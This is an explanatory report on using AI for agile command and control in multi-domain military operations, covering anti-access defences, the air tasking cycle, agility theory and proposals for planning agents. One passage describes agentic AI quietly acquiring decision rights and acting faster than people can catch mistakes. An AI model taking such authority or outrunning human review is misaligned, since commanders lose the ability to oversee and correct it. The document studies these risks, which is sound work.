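# Artificial intelligence for agile command and control in multi-domain operations

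## Commanding forces across domains against anti-access defences

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Multi-domain operations combine actions on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in cyberspace and in the electromagnetic spectrum, which includes the radio, radar and other frequencies that forces use to sense and communicate. The United States and several allies are trying to build command systems that can plan such operations quickly, and they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do part of the work. They usually argue that long-range missiles, jamming and constant surveillance will force units to spread out and make plans out of date soon after staffs have written them. Under those conditions, commanders want agility, which is the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances,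 and speed is only one part of it.

### From a mission to a set of orders

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025) divides C2 into planning, preparing, executing and assessing, which all happen at once. Some officers watch today's operation while others rehearse tomorrow's and others draft the one after that.

Between receiving a mission and issuing orders, a staff works through a fairly standard sequence. It first establishes what the higher headquarters wants, which forces are available and how the enemy could respond. Planners then draft several courses of action, which are alternative plans for which units do what, where and when. They wargame each one against likely enemy responses, compare the results and take a recommendation to the commander, who picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to do more work. Once the commander has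 decided, the staff writes the orders. Although the steps are listed in sequence, staffs can work on several at the same time, according to The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning Process for Air (JOPPA)*.

A good order includes the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired end state that lets subordinates act without further orders. Commanding by intent and delegating execution to subordinates is called mission command. The U.S. Air Force made it the central tenet of its doctrine in 2021, after concluding that its increasingly centralised command practices were poorly suited to war against an equally capable enemy.

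Once an operation begins, much of the work passes to battle managers, the officers and enlisted specialists who direct units and match them to tasks. In April 2010, for example, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed much of Europe's airspace, including supply routes to Iraq and Afghanistan. Air Force battle managers rerouted more than 600 missions, which carried over 17,000 tons of supplies and 47,000 people.

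### What changes when several domains must work together

Space and cyber forces plan differently from air forces. Lingel, Hagen and colleagues (2020), in *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, explain why this makes them difficult to include in an air plan. A satellite may pass over the target only at certain times. Gaining access to an enemy network can take far longer than planning an air raid, and the tool that exploits the access may work only once. Cyber planners may also have to work through a series of routers, firewalls and user accounts to reach their target, rather than simply picking points to hit as air planners do.

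Some of these actions also need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. Much of the discussion is classified above the level at which an air headquarters normally works, so it has to take place in special facilities. Human liaison officers coordinate between the organisations involved. Lingel and colleagues found that attempts to combine air operations with space or cyber operations were rare, slow and full of errors.

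Poorly connected systems make it harder to command forces across domains. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes "swivel chair" work in *Defense Command and Control* (2025), in which an analyst reads data off several systems and types it by hand into another. Creviston (2020), in *Transforming DOD for Agile Multidomain Command and Control*, traces this to the way the services buy equipment, with each building for its own domain and someone synchronising the results afterwards. Poor connections also limit how commanders can assign decision rights, meaning who is entitled to decide what within a command organisation. A commander may want to hand the air defence of one sector to an officer in the field but find that the network cannot carry the necessary data to that officer.

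### Anti-access defences, and why they scatter forces

Anti-access and area denial, or A2/AD, covers weapons, sensors and jamming meant to keep an opponent out of a region or restrict what it can do there. The usual example is long-range missiles that threaten ships and airfields, together with the radars and satellites that find their targets. *A2/AD and the missile threat*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, uses the term for both a capability and a strategy. Area denial is the weaker version, which wears an attacker down until winning no longer seems worth it, and anti-access is the broader one.

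The idea of anti-access defence is as old as war. The analyst Bryan Clark told LaGrone (2016), in *CNO Richardson*, that the label "A2/AD" spread around 2000, while a Pentagon office was studying China's military. It then moved to Europe and quickly became NATO jargon, according to DSIAC's *Demystifying the A2/AD Buzz*.

Aircraft are most vulnerable on the ground. *Implementing New Airpower Concepts* (Mulgund, 2026) describes the US Air Force's response, known as agile combat employment. Well before any crisis, officials negotiate access to foreign airfields and store equipment near them. When conflict threatens, aircraft leave the large main bases for clusters of smaller ones, and they may move again once fighting starts. They come together with other forces to strike, then land at sites chosen according to the state of the battle, not fixed in advance. *PACAF Deputy* (Hadley, 2024) reported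 plans for a Pacific exercise with nearly 300 aircraft at 25 locations.

None of this is new either, and staffs managed it without computers in the Second World War. Mulgund points to the American bombers, which flew from airfields scattered across eastern England so that no single German raid could cripple them. After the Normandy landings, the headquarters of the Ninth Air Force told its engineers it needed more airfields whenever the front had moved more than 60 miles from its fighter groups.

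Headquarters are also targets. The US air operations centres in Hawaii and at Ramstein in Germany, which would run an air war against China or Russia, are in unhardened buildings above ground, according to Lingel and colleagues. The U.S. Air Force therefore wants to be able to delegate all planning and direction of operations to subordinate commanders, a practice it calls distributed control. As of January 2025, it still preferred to control operations centrally when it could.

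### Are the defences as solid as the maps suggest?

Maps of A2/AD tend to show large red circles, implying that anything crossing the line gets shot down. By 2016, Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, objected to this picture. In *Chief of Naval Operations Adm. John Richardson*, he announced that the Navy would avoid the bare acronym because it meant an impenetrable zone to some people, a family of technologies to others and a strategy to others still. He also argued, as Business Insider reported, that denial was only something the defender hoped for, because hitting a moving ship at long range takes a complicated chain of events, every link of which has to work. According to Tangredi, in *CNO vs A2AD*, the rest of the Pentagon took little notice, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who had used the term for over 15 years, saw no reason to stop.

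A 2019 study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency supported the admiral on technical grounds. It examined Russian missiles around the Baltic and concluded that they "do not create any large, impenetrable bubble", as quoted in Alert 5's *Swedish Defence Research Agency says Russia’s A2/AD bubble can be defeated*. Part of the evidence was that Israel kept bombing targets in Syria despite the threat of modern Russian air defences. Romeo Squared (2019) highlighted the study's finding that the S-400, a Russian air defence system, may have an effective range of as little as 20 to 35 kilometres against a low-flying opponent. The curve of the Earth hides low aircraft from a radar on the ground, so the crew does not know where to aim its missiles.

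This seems right, but the finding covers only Russian systems in one region. The same researchers called those systems capable in Foreign Policy's *Don't Believe the Russian Hype* (2019), and a defence with gaps can still sink ships and crater runways.

### A slow plan: the air tasking cycle

The standard example of planning that is too slow for such a war is the air tasking cycle. Its product, the air tasking order, tells the aircraft in a theatre what to do for one day. The U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) sets out six stages:

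1. The commander sets objectives and gives guidance.
2. Staff develop targets that would serve those objectives.
3. Planners work out which weapons suit each target and allocate aircraft.
4. The staff writes the order and sends it out.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and fly them.
6. Analysts assess the results.

Detailed planning generally starts 72 hours before execution, although the whole process can take from 44 to 96 hours. Because a new order takes effect every day, at least five are usually in progress at once, from one that is only a set of objectives to one whose results are still coming in. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) describes newly revised targeting doctrine that keeps the cycle's six stages.

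Some of the delay is physical, since ground crews have to prepare aircraft and pilots have to fly long distances. Much of the rest comes from coordination meetings. Lingel and colleagues credit the cycle with careful choice of weapons, legal review and lower risk to crews and civilians, and they judge that it works well against stationary targets. They worry about a war in which the enemy moves first. If an opponent can get what it wants in 60 hours, a 72-hour cycle will not work well unless the plans made beforehand were almost perfect.

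In what the U.S. Air Force calls dynamic targeting, aircraft already flying or on alert can strike within minutes of new information. The service says it is a misperception that an air force needs three days' notice to hit anything, as critics of the cycle sometimes suggest. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 79 per cent of the points that aircraft aimed at belonged to targets planned outside the cycle, according to figures that Lingel and colleagues cite. They add that such sorties are riskier and less efficient, and that a small share of the headquarters staff arranges them, mostly by hand.

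### CJADC2 and the kinds of AI on offer

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, is the US effort to connect sensors, forces and commanders across services and allies. It is a concept to guide spending, not a single system to buy. The Department of Defense began in 2019 with the slogan "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people in the field now largely regard that ambition as unrealistic. The department added "combined" to the name in 2023, when it brought in partner nations, and development continues through exercises with allies (The Watch, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* describes a version in which software would find the best platform to attack a given target, or the unit best placed to meet a new threat.

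The Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's part of this effort, connects Air Force and Space Force programmes so that commanders can run operations from many separate places. Its budget request for fiscal 2026 was $1,040.5 million, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*.

"AI" in these plans can mean very different kinds of software. Optimisation programs search for the best allocation of resources within stated limits, such as which aircraft should go to which target given the fuel available. Ten aircraft can be assigned to ten targets, one to each, in 3,628,800 ways, which is too many for planners to compare by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, according to a score that its designers choose. Language models learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them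 to summarise reports, answer questions and draft plans. Agentic AI is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own queries, tools and subtasks. Most proposals put such software into a human-machine team, in which people and software work on one task and are judged by their joint result.

### The case for AI in six premises

Niewood, Lee and Grant (2021), in *Envisioning a New Command & Control (C2) Architecture for All-Domain Operations*, give a compact version of the argument for the research organisation MITRE. An enemy grabs territory quickly and uses A2/AD to hold off everyone who might take it back. The defenders must find and hit large numbers of mobile launchers, soon, with whatever they have nearby. Existing command systems make planning at that speed "difficult if not impossible", so machines should match sensors and weapons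 to targets while officers review and approve. Pulled apart, and with the conditions it needs made explicit, the case looks like this:

1. Anti-access threats demand frequent replanning.
2. Human staffs cannot replan fast enough.
3. AI can produce sound plans faster.
4. Commanders with AI decide better than commanders without it.
5. The gain survives lost links and deception.
6. All this can be shown before the system is relied on.

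The fourth premise does not follow from the third. In *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI*, Shanahan (2024), a retired Air Force lieutenant general who worked on the Pentagon's AI effort Project Maven, argues that AI in command is worth having only if outcomes are significantly better than they would have been without it. Producing a plan quickly does not show that outcomes meet this standard.

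### Do anti-access threats demand frequent replanning?

A2/AD is not the only reason commanders need to replan. The Iraq figure comes from a campaign in which the coalition controlled the sky, and the 2010 ash cloud disrupted plans without any enemy involvement. Anti-access weapons add to the need because they make a commander's own forces move. In Iraq the targets moved, while the big bases and headquarters mostly stayed put. Under agile combat employment, the runway a pilot returns to may change while the pilot is in the air, and every such change affects whoever was counting on the fuel and bombs stored there.

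The war with Iran also provides slight recent evidence for this. Air Force officials said that the war had sped up work to give tanker aircraft better connections, and that KC-135 tanker crews needed a better picture of the battle (Novelly, 2026, *Iran war ‘accelerated’ key tanker connectivity upgrades, top Air Force officials say*).

The Swedish objection that the defences are porous does little to weaken the case for replanning. If they are porous, an air force can get through by flying low, jamming radars and hitting launchers before they move, but the openings this creates are short and have to coincide. Impenetrable defences would require less replanning, because forces would avoid them.

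Preparation and delegation do more to weaken the premise, because with them a change in circumstances does not always require the central staff to act. Dispersal depends on agreements with host countries and on stocks of supplies, both of which must be arranged long in advance, however quickly a headquarters plans. A squadron that understands the commander's intent can also adapt without a new plan from above. Even in the fictional battle that Niewood and colleagues use to illustrate their system, units that lose contact carry on with the tasks they already have.

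The premise also lacks a figure for how "frequent" changes to a plan would be. RAND's 60 hours is an illustration, MITRE's battle is invented, and Iraq in 2003 was a different kind of war. The evidence strongly supports the premise that much of a three-day plan will need changing before it runs out, but there is little evidence that a whole theatre will need a new plan every few minutes.

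## What agility in command means, and when speed reduces it

A headquarters can change its plans quickly and still cope badly with anything it did not expect. For this reason, researchers who study command have mostly avoided judging command systems by how quickly they replan, even if much of a three-day plan will need changing before it runs out.

### Alberts' definition and its six components

David Alberts's 2011 book *Agility Advantage*, from the Pentagon's research programme on command and control, gives the usual definition of agility as the ability to "effect", "cope with" or "exploit" change. An earlier version had only "cope with", which some people took to mean reacting to trouble. Colleagues persuaded Alberts to add the other two verbs, so the definition also covers a commander who forces a change on the enemy or takes advantage of a lucky one.

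Success here means keeping performance within a range the organisation considers acceptable, so an agile headquarters does not have to be equally good at everything. Alberts also thinks that agility is a waste of money where conditions will not change, and that an organisation in that position should optimise for the conditions it has.

He divides agility into six components. The table gives the kind of change that calls for each one, with an invented military example.

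| Component | When it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Time is short | A headquarters spots a newly arrived missile battery and diverts a strike before the aircraft come within range |
| Versatility | The mission changes | A staff that was planning air strikes takes on an evacuation of civilians |
| Flexibility | The chosen method does not work | Fog closes the tankers' airfield, and planners switch to a second refuelling route |
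| Resilience | The force suffers damage | Engineers reopen a cratered runway the same day |
| Innovativeness | No known method is good enough | Crews facing an unfamiliar jammer invent a new way to navigate |
| Adaptability | The organisation itself is wrong for the job | A general breaks up the central planning staff and sends its officers to dispersed bases |

Alberts believes that these six cover every way of coping with change, but he calls this a hypothesis.

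### Why speed is only one part

Responsiveness is the component closest to speed. Alberts breaks response time into the time it takes to detect a change, decide what to do, act, and wait for the action to take effect. Planning software mostly shortens the decision. Suppose a headquarters needs two hours to notice that the enemy has moved, six to choose a response, ten to arm aircraft and fly them to the target, and two more for the strike to take effect. Software that cuts the six hours to six minutes reduces the total from 20 hours to a little over 14. Good warning might save more, because a commander who sees a change coming can start responding before it happens.

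Some changes need no response. A radio network with 50 per cent spare capacity can absorb a surge in traffic without anyone making a decision. Alberts calls this passive agility. When a change requires action, he considers responsiveness necessary but not sufficient, because the response also has to work.

Robustness and resilience are also narrower than agility. A robust headquarters keeps working through a bombardment, perhaps because it is in a bunker. A resilient one loses power but is running again an hour later. An agile one might do either, and might also notice that the bombardment has revealed where the enemy's launchers are and send aircraft after them. The terminology is rather inconsistent. Alberts used to call versatility "robustness", but changed the name because people understood "robustness" in too many ways. Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile,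 Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, distinguish more simply between surviving a shock by staying the same and surviving it by changing. They want a command system to be capable of both.

Alberts admits that part of his argument is "tautological", since better agility improves the chances of success in unexpected circumstances by definition. His claims about what makes an organisation agile could turn out false, and his evidence for them is thinner. He lists habits that inhibit agility, including optimised processes, reliance on approved planning scenarios and an overly simple model of reality. He bases the list on decades of watching organisations and on the logic of his own model. NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report* later added retrospective case studies and simulation experiments. But in the 2016 article *Agility Quotient (AQ)*, Alberts warns that the case studies cover an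 extremely small sample of stresses, which may not resemble future ones.

Still, the list should concern designers of military AI, because a program that has learned to plan in a simulator is an optimised process, and someone had to approve the simulator's scenarios.

### Boyd's loop and Brehmer's objection

Much of the enthusiasm for speed goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist who died in 1997. His observe-orient-decide-act loop, or OODA loop, describes someone who takes in information, makes sense of it, chooses an action and carries it out, then observes the result and starts again. Boyd began with mock dogfights between two prototype fighters in 1974 and went on to study air combat over Korea, according to Robinson, in *OODA Loop or Coffee Break?*

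The most widely circulated version of Boyd's briefing, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, dates from 1987, and Air University Press published it after his death (Boyd, 2018). It advises fighting "at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better still, getting inside their loop. Boyd argues that quick and varied moves make the enemy's picture of events wrong before the enemy can act on it. The enemy then overreacts to some things and underreacts to others, until the whole organisation falls into confusion. A commander can cause this by saving time or by making the enemy lose it, so clouding an opponent's view can help as much as moving faster.

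The aircraft that gave Boyd the idea did not win on speed alone. He wanted a fighter that could lose energy as quickly as it gained it, so that a pursuer would overshoot. His editor, Grant Hammond, says rapidity in Boyd's sense included knowing when to slow down.

The Swedish researcher Berndt Brehmer thought the OODA loop was too simple a description of a headquarters. As Simpson and colleagues summarise the criticism, it leaves out the command concept, planning, delays and any criteria for stopping, and so makes speed look like the aim. A pilot can see almost at once whether a turn has worked, but a theatre commander may wait hours to see the effect of an order. If an order takes two hours to have any visible effect and the commander reconsiders every ten minutes, twelve new orders could go out before anyone knows whether the original one was right. Most of them would be corrections to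 a problem that was already being solved. Brehmer's 2005 version, the dynamic OODA loop, includes the missing functions and delays, which lets a staff see where its time goes.

Boyd's defenders reasonably answer that orientation is by far the most important part of the loop. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* imagines two sides, one with an inherently faster loop. The faster side acts promptly in the wrong direction, which helps its opponent, and the slower side keeps the initiative because it understands the situation better. This reading seems faithful to Boyd, but it does not help anyone who wants to use the loop to design a headquarters, because the loop still leaves out planning and delays.

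Acting slowly can also fail. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) point out in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that whatever a commander observed at the start of a cycle may have changed by the time the order takes effect. A process deliberately slowed to keep up with these changes may miss the time when action would still be useful. Their paper is about attempts to influence people's beliefs, but the same problem applies to a mobile missile launcher.

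### Who decides, who talks to whom, and who knows what

The OODA loop follows a single decision-maker. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, note that it therefore omits the limits of each person's authority, the dealings between levels of command and the flow of information. They turn instead to a scheme from 2006 by Alberts and Hayes, in *Understanding Command and Control*, which describes any way of commanding by its position on three dimensions:

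- **Allocation of decision rights.** One commander may decide everything, or many people may each be entitled to decide something.
- **Patterns of interaction.** Officers may communicate only up and down the chain of command, or with anyone who can help.
- **Distribution of information.** The full picture may stay at headquarters or reach everyone.

The air tasking cycle is towards the centralised end of all three dimensions. One headquarters decides, orders come down from it, and the centre has the most complete information. Distributed control, which the U.S. Air Force wants as a fallback, would make the cycle less centralised on all three. Changing only one can make things worse, for example if decision rights move to the field but the data do not. Alberts warns that the approach a commander selects may not be the one people actually follow.

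No position in this space is best for every operation. *C2 by Design* (Alberts, Conley and colleagues, 2015) recommends tailoring the command approach to each operation, and Alberts and Vassiliou report that case studies of complex missions support the idea that success requires an appropriate approach. A force's agility then depends on how many approaches it can adopt, how well each copes with change, and whether commanders can switch between them when they need to. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026) describes rivals who set out to disrupt the information, communications and decision-making on which US forces depend. Such rivals can easily disrupt a force that can only command from the centre, which is a reason to have more than one approach.

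Software can move a force through this space without anyone intending it. Richard and colleagues describe three ways agentic AI does this. An agent that chooses which databases to query influences what the commander considers, so it acquires a share of the decision rights. Agents that pass tasks to each other replace conversations between staff officers. An agent with a memory gives the next shift background that nobody on it had before. The researchers infer these effects from how agents work and have not measured them in a headquarters. The inference is plausible, though, and it means that software sold as a faster planning tool can also change how a force is organised.

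### Scoring two systems on twenty circumstances

Alberts suggests measuring agility by listing the missions and circumstances that a force might face, judging whether it would succeed in each, and combining the results into a score. The simplest score is the share of circumstances that the force would handle acceptably.

Two imaginary planning systems are scored by the share of 20 listed circumstances they can handle. System A answers in one minute and handles 8 (40 per cent), while System B takes ten minutes and handles 14 (70 per cent). B is more agile by this measure, although it takes ten times as long.

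Counting each circumstance equally is a strong assumption, because some are far more likely than others. To weight them, the analyst gives each circumstance a probability and adds up the probabilities of those that a system can handle. The result depends on which circumstances each system handles, and not just how many. Suppose they divide like this:

| Circumstances | Number | Likelihood of each | Combined likelihood |
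|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems cope | 6 | 8% | 48% |
| Only A copes | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| Only B copes | 8 | 2% | 16% |
| Neither copes | 4 | 1.5% | 6% |

A now scores 78 per cent (48 + 30) and B scores 64 per cent (48 + 16). The ranking has reversed because the two circumstances only A can handle together come up more often than the eight only B can handle. If B could handle everything A could, A could not outscore B under any set of probabilities.

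Deadlines can also reverse the ranking. Suppose all circumstances count equally again, but in some of them an answer is useless after five minutes because missiles are already on the way. A meets every deadline and keeps its 8 circumstances, while B loses one of its 14 for each deadline it misses. The systems tie if B misses six deadlines, and A wins 8 to 7 if B misses seven. Speed therefore matters much more in a war with many five-minute deadlines than in one where most decisions can wait a quarter of an hour.

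The result can reverse again if failure in even one rare circumstance does much more harm than failure in the others. With the probabilities in the table, A fails 22 per cent of the time and B 36 per cent. If every failure does one unit of harm, A's expected harm is 0.22 and B's is 0.36. Suppose one of the eight circumstances that only B can handle is a surprise attack, still with a likelihood of 2 per cent, in which failure does 20 units of harm. A's expected harm then rises by 0.02 × 19, or 0.38, to 0.60, while B's stays at 0.36.

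All of this depends on which scenarios are on the list. Alberts warns that preconceptions and groupthink will limit the choice, with some analysts concentrating on the most likely situations and others on the most stressful. He proposes an "agility quotient", modelled on intelligence tests, that could measure potential agility without scenarios, and calls for experiments to find out which traits predict agility. Until there is a validated test of that kind, a buyer who is told that a system replans in one minute also needs to know which circumstances the vendor tried and what happened in the ones the system got wrong.

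### The fragility trap

Simpson and colleagues think that the pursuit of speed can produce something like system A. Their concern is with theatre-level command, where decisions affect the course of a war, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Commanders at this level have to serve national objectives, which includes knowing when not to fight. Their worst mistakes may be irreversible.
2. The events that matter most to them, such as the outbreak of a major war, are rare, and the enemy will try to make them as surprising as possible.
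3. A learning program builds a simplified picture of the world from its data. If it has learned four kinds of enemy behaviour, it may assign a new kind to whichever of the four looks closest, with high confidence.
4. More data will not reliably correct this. Nobody has data from future wars, so designers have to simulate them, and they build their own assumptions about the enemy into the simulation. Frequent retraining can produce a steady supply of updated models that are all wrong in the same way.
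5. Decisions at machine speed leave people little time to catch a mistake before its effects spread.
6. Automation improves performance on complicated but well-understood work. As forces extend it to decisions that need context and judgement, more of the risk comes to rest on the accuracy of the model.

So the command system gets better at what it has trained for while becoming more vulnerable to the rare events that could destroy it. This vulnerability is easy to miss because only the improvement is visible from day to day. Deception and lost data would make the system even more vulnerable.

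Simpson and colleagues take their definition of "fragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb. A system is fragile if harm grows faster than the shock that causes it. If harm equals the square of the shock, for example, two shocks of size 2 do 8 units of harm in total, while a single shock of size 4 does 16. Such a system can withstand years of small disturbances and then collapse in a large one.

Speed also creates more opportunities for error. The paper asks whether a force should automate lethal decisions on a prediction with 99 per cent confidence, given the possible consequences of the remaining 1 per cent. If the confidence is accurate and the errors are independent, a staff that makes ten such decisions has just under a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong. A machine that makes a hundred in the same time has about a 63 per cent chance.

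This argument is conceptual, and the paper does not test it by building a command system and observing how it fails. Its closest thing to a real case is an analogy with stock market "flash crashes", in which automated traders acted too quickly for people to intervene. The analogy shows that fast programs can amplify each other's actions, but not how often that would happen between two armed forces.

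The bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with human staffs, who are also fragile. Alberts blames American difficulties in Iraq and Afghanistan on organisations with nearly all the bad habits on his list, including unrealistic assumptions about what would follow the fall of Saddam Hussein. Simpson and colleagues concede that human commanders face similar problems in novel situations, and that the lessons of military history may hinder them. To show that AI makes command more fragile, they would need evidence that it fails worse than the staff it replaces, or that it fails too fast for anyone to intervene. The second argument is stronger, but it applies only when the AI acts without waiting for approval.

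Their view of AI is also dated, since it fits a program that sorts events into a fixed set of labels. A language model can respond to a situation that nobody labelled in advance, although its answer may be bad and still be confidently worded.

### Can an optimiser pursue agility directly?

Simpson and colleagues raise the obvious objection to the trap, that designers do not have to optimise for speed. They accept that multi-objective optimisation could balance responsiveness against flexibility and resilience.

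Such a program looks for plans that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. Suppose one plan hits 20 targets and uses every tanker aircraft, while another hits 17 and keeps four tankers in reserve. The program presents both, and the commander chooses. If a designer instead decides beforehand that a spare tanker is worth half a target, the plans score 20 and 19, so the program presents only the first and the commander never learns of the option to keep tankers in reserve. Simpson and colleagues consider a fixed weighting like this to be effectively a single objective.

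This reply is stronger than the paper acknowledges. A reserve is useful in situations nobody has foreseen, and a program can count spare tankers, or the options still open, without predicting how they will be used, so optimisation does not have to cause fragility. Political consequences are much harder to count. According to the paper, it is doubtful that anyone can turn a commander's understanding of strategy into a set of metrics, and an optimiser cannot protect something that is missing from its objectives. The reply therefore answers the complaint about speed but leaves the complaint about incomplete models largely unanswered.

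### Antifragility and its limits

Simpson and colleagues propose two safeguards. One is to limit what the AI decides, according to how urgent the decision is and how bad a mistake would be. They would consider full automation for defence against a volley of hypersonic missiles, where doing nothing is disastrous, but not for approving a hypersonic attack. In the imaginary example, this amounts to keeping both systems, A and B, which together handle 16 of the 20 circumstances if somebody can recognise in time which one to use.

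The other safeguard is antifragility, Taleb's word for a system that improves as a result of shocks. A resilient headquarters recovers from a cyberattack and carries on as before. An antifragile one comes out better prepared for a worse attack. Since waiting for real disasters is a poor way to learn, the idea is to cause small ones on purpose:

1. A "chaos team" invents extreme or unlikely scenarios, or deliberately breaks parts of the network.
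2. The command system, including its people, tries to cope.
3. Developers work out why it failed and what it should have done.
4. They retrain it to handle that shock and harsher ones.
5. The organisation stores the lesson and the team looks for another weakness.

Software engineers already do some of this and call it chaos engineering. Developers could also reward a second AI for finding scenarios that make the command system fail.

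Much of this resembles demanding military exercises with better record-keeping. Forces that seldom let an exercise go badly could still learn a lot from a team assigned to make it fail. Simpson and colleagues present a design but no trial results, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Preparing for extreme events also takes money and staff time, and a model retrained on them might get worse at ordinary work unless developers check for this.

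Another problem is that the chaos team belongs to the same armed force as everyone else. The paper warns that simulated data carry the assumptions of the military culture that produces them, and invented shocks will too. This matters less when the team cuts network links at random, because that requires no theory of the enemy and still tests whether the system can work without those links. Inventing a strategy that an enemy has not yet thought of is much harder, and data about the enemy will usually be far scarcer than data about one's own side. Outsiders could help with that, though they would still be guessing.

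Real war provides better lessons, but a force has to survive to use them. Simpson and colleagues say that rare catastrophes are valuable only if they are "initially survivable". An air force that loses one squadron to a new missile can warn the others, but it may have nobody left to retrain if it loses its main headquarters, most of its tankers or the war itself. There may also be no time to retrain. In the 60-hour war that RAND used as its illustration, an air force on a daily cycle would complete two full days of orders before the enemy achieved its aims.

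## Which command tasks researchers propose to give to AI

Replanning involves many tasks, from working out where everyone is to noticing that the new plan is failing. Researchers have proposed using AI for each of them, but they disagree about whether to add AI to the existing steps or redesign the steps around it.

### From narrow programs to agents

The earliest of the main agendas is the Futures and Concepts Center's *Operationalizing Artificial Intelligence for Multi-Domain Operations* (2019), a US Army study. It argued that fighting through anti-access defences at the necessary speed and scale requires decisions "beyond human cognitive ability". Each AI program of the time could do only one narrow task, so the study proposed stacking programs in three layers. The bottom layer would interpret data from individual sensors. The middle layer would combine the results within a function such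 as intelligence, and the top layer would connect intelligence with firepower and command, so that a force could find and hit a missile launcher. The study drew on tabletop exercises and a five-day seminar, and did not test any software.

A year later, Lingel and colleagues first looked for places to insert AI into the air tasking cycle, but this tied them to the cycle's existing problems, so they started again from three missions: destroying a mobile air defence system, evacuating civilians after a nuclear accident abroad, and running hundreds of small surveillance drones over about 10,000 square kilometres. For each mission, they drew the steps a headquarters might follow ten years later, marked where people would probably have to stay involved, and matched other steps to types of AI. They identified ten tasks for software, but only one, clearing airspace, was useful in all three missions,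 so a tool that helps with one operation may be of little use in another.

In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, Army researchers McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) propose merging the drafting of courses of action with their analysis. Their imagined software would estimate the results of each choice while officers are still making it, and would keep updating the plan once fighting starts. In one of their fictional examples, a major's unit comes under jamming, and the major's copy of the software infers what other units probably know and therefore which plan they are likely to choose. The paper places most of this in the far future, although a companion paper described a language model that drafts courses of action.

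The newest proposals rely on agentic AI. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), from Brazil's Aeronautics Institute of Technology, would have agents fetch data and run other programs for all three Brazilian armed services. The agents would support decisions, analyse situations, study feasibility and suggest countermeasures. These agents need wide access to databases and sensors, so the proposal also covers permissions and security. In the same year, Richard and colleagues addressed how to test such agents.

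Some of these tools now exist, at least as prototypes. In 2020 Lingel and colleagues found that few command technologies from military research agencies had reached the air operations centres, and that none of those used AI. By early 2026 six companies had built tools that draft courses of action for the Air Force, but none of the tools was ready for operational use, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. Certifying new software for classified networks can take months.

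### Understanding the situation

A common operational picture is a shared display of friendly forces, enemy forces and everyone else in the area. The Futures and Concepts Center wanted several programs to maintain it and another to tailor it to each commander. Lingel and colleagues proposed computer vision to recognise objects in images and language software to extract facts from chat messages and briefings. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) similarly combines photographs, video, speech and text.

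Lingel and colleagues warn that a program built to recognise people and cars in photographs can do badly on military vehicles in satellite images, even after retraining on what looks like enough data. Corbett (2026) writes in *AGAMOTTO*, a paper from the US Army Cyber Institute, that Army command systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty. A missile battery that somebody saw five minutes ago may therefore look the same on the map as one that a program only inferred.

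Enemy intent is harder still, because no sensor can observe it directly. McDowell and colleagues propose software that would anticipate the enemy's moves, including the opposing commander's biases, but they do not demonstrate it. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much language models still have to improve. It tested twenty models on mission analysis, in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a plan. Each of its ten fictional crises came with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and partly contradictory. Planning experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the resulting briefs.

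The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. In the main comparison, models met 58 per cent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 per cent when they had to combine several facts, and 33 per cent when they had to infer it. They did poorly at anticipating decisions, meeting only 38 per cent of the requirements on decision points and "named areas of interest", which are places to watch for signs of what the enemy is doing.

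About 60 per cent of the failures were omissions. A busy officer could easily miss these, because every sentence in the brief may be correct. The benchmark includes no briefs written by human staffs, so it shows that the models are unreliable at this job but not that they are worse than people.

### Making and comparing plans

Lingel and colleagues suggested drafting plans with expert systems, which apply rules taken from specialists, and automated planners, which search for actions that lead from the present situation to a goal. McDowell and colleagues proposed also letting officers revise plans by talking to the software. An officer could ask for an approach from the opposite direction, or point at part of a plan and say "fix that", and the software would redraft the plan and estimate the new risks.

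Simulation could help a commander compare the results. The Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme calls for a built-in simulation tool, and Corbett is developing one for small units. A leader draws a route in widely used military mapping software, and the prototype simulates the mission in 3D. It works for a squad of about ten soldiers and helps the leader estimate how long a move will take and at what range shooting might start. But the simulated soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings or call for artillery.

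The prototype failed when it had to create a plan. Corbett trained a learning program five times, with different settings, to find a way of destroying an enemy squad. Each run took less than four hours, within the six-hour limit, but none produced an acceptable balance of enemy and friendly losses. Multi-domain planning would be much harder because the simulator would also have to represent jamming, satellites and attacks on networks.

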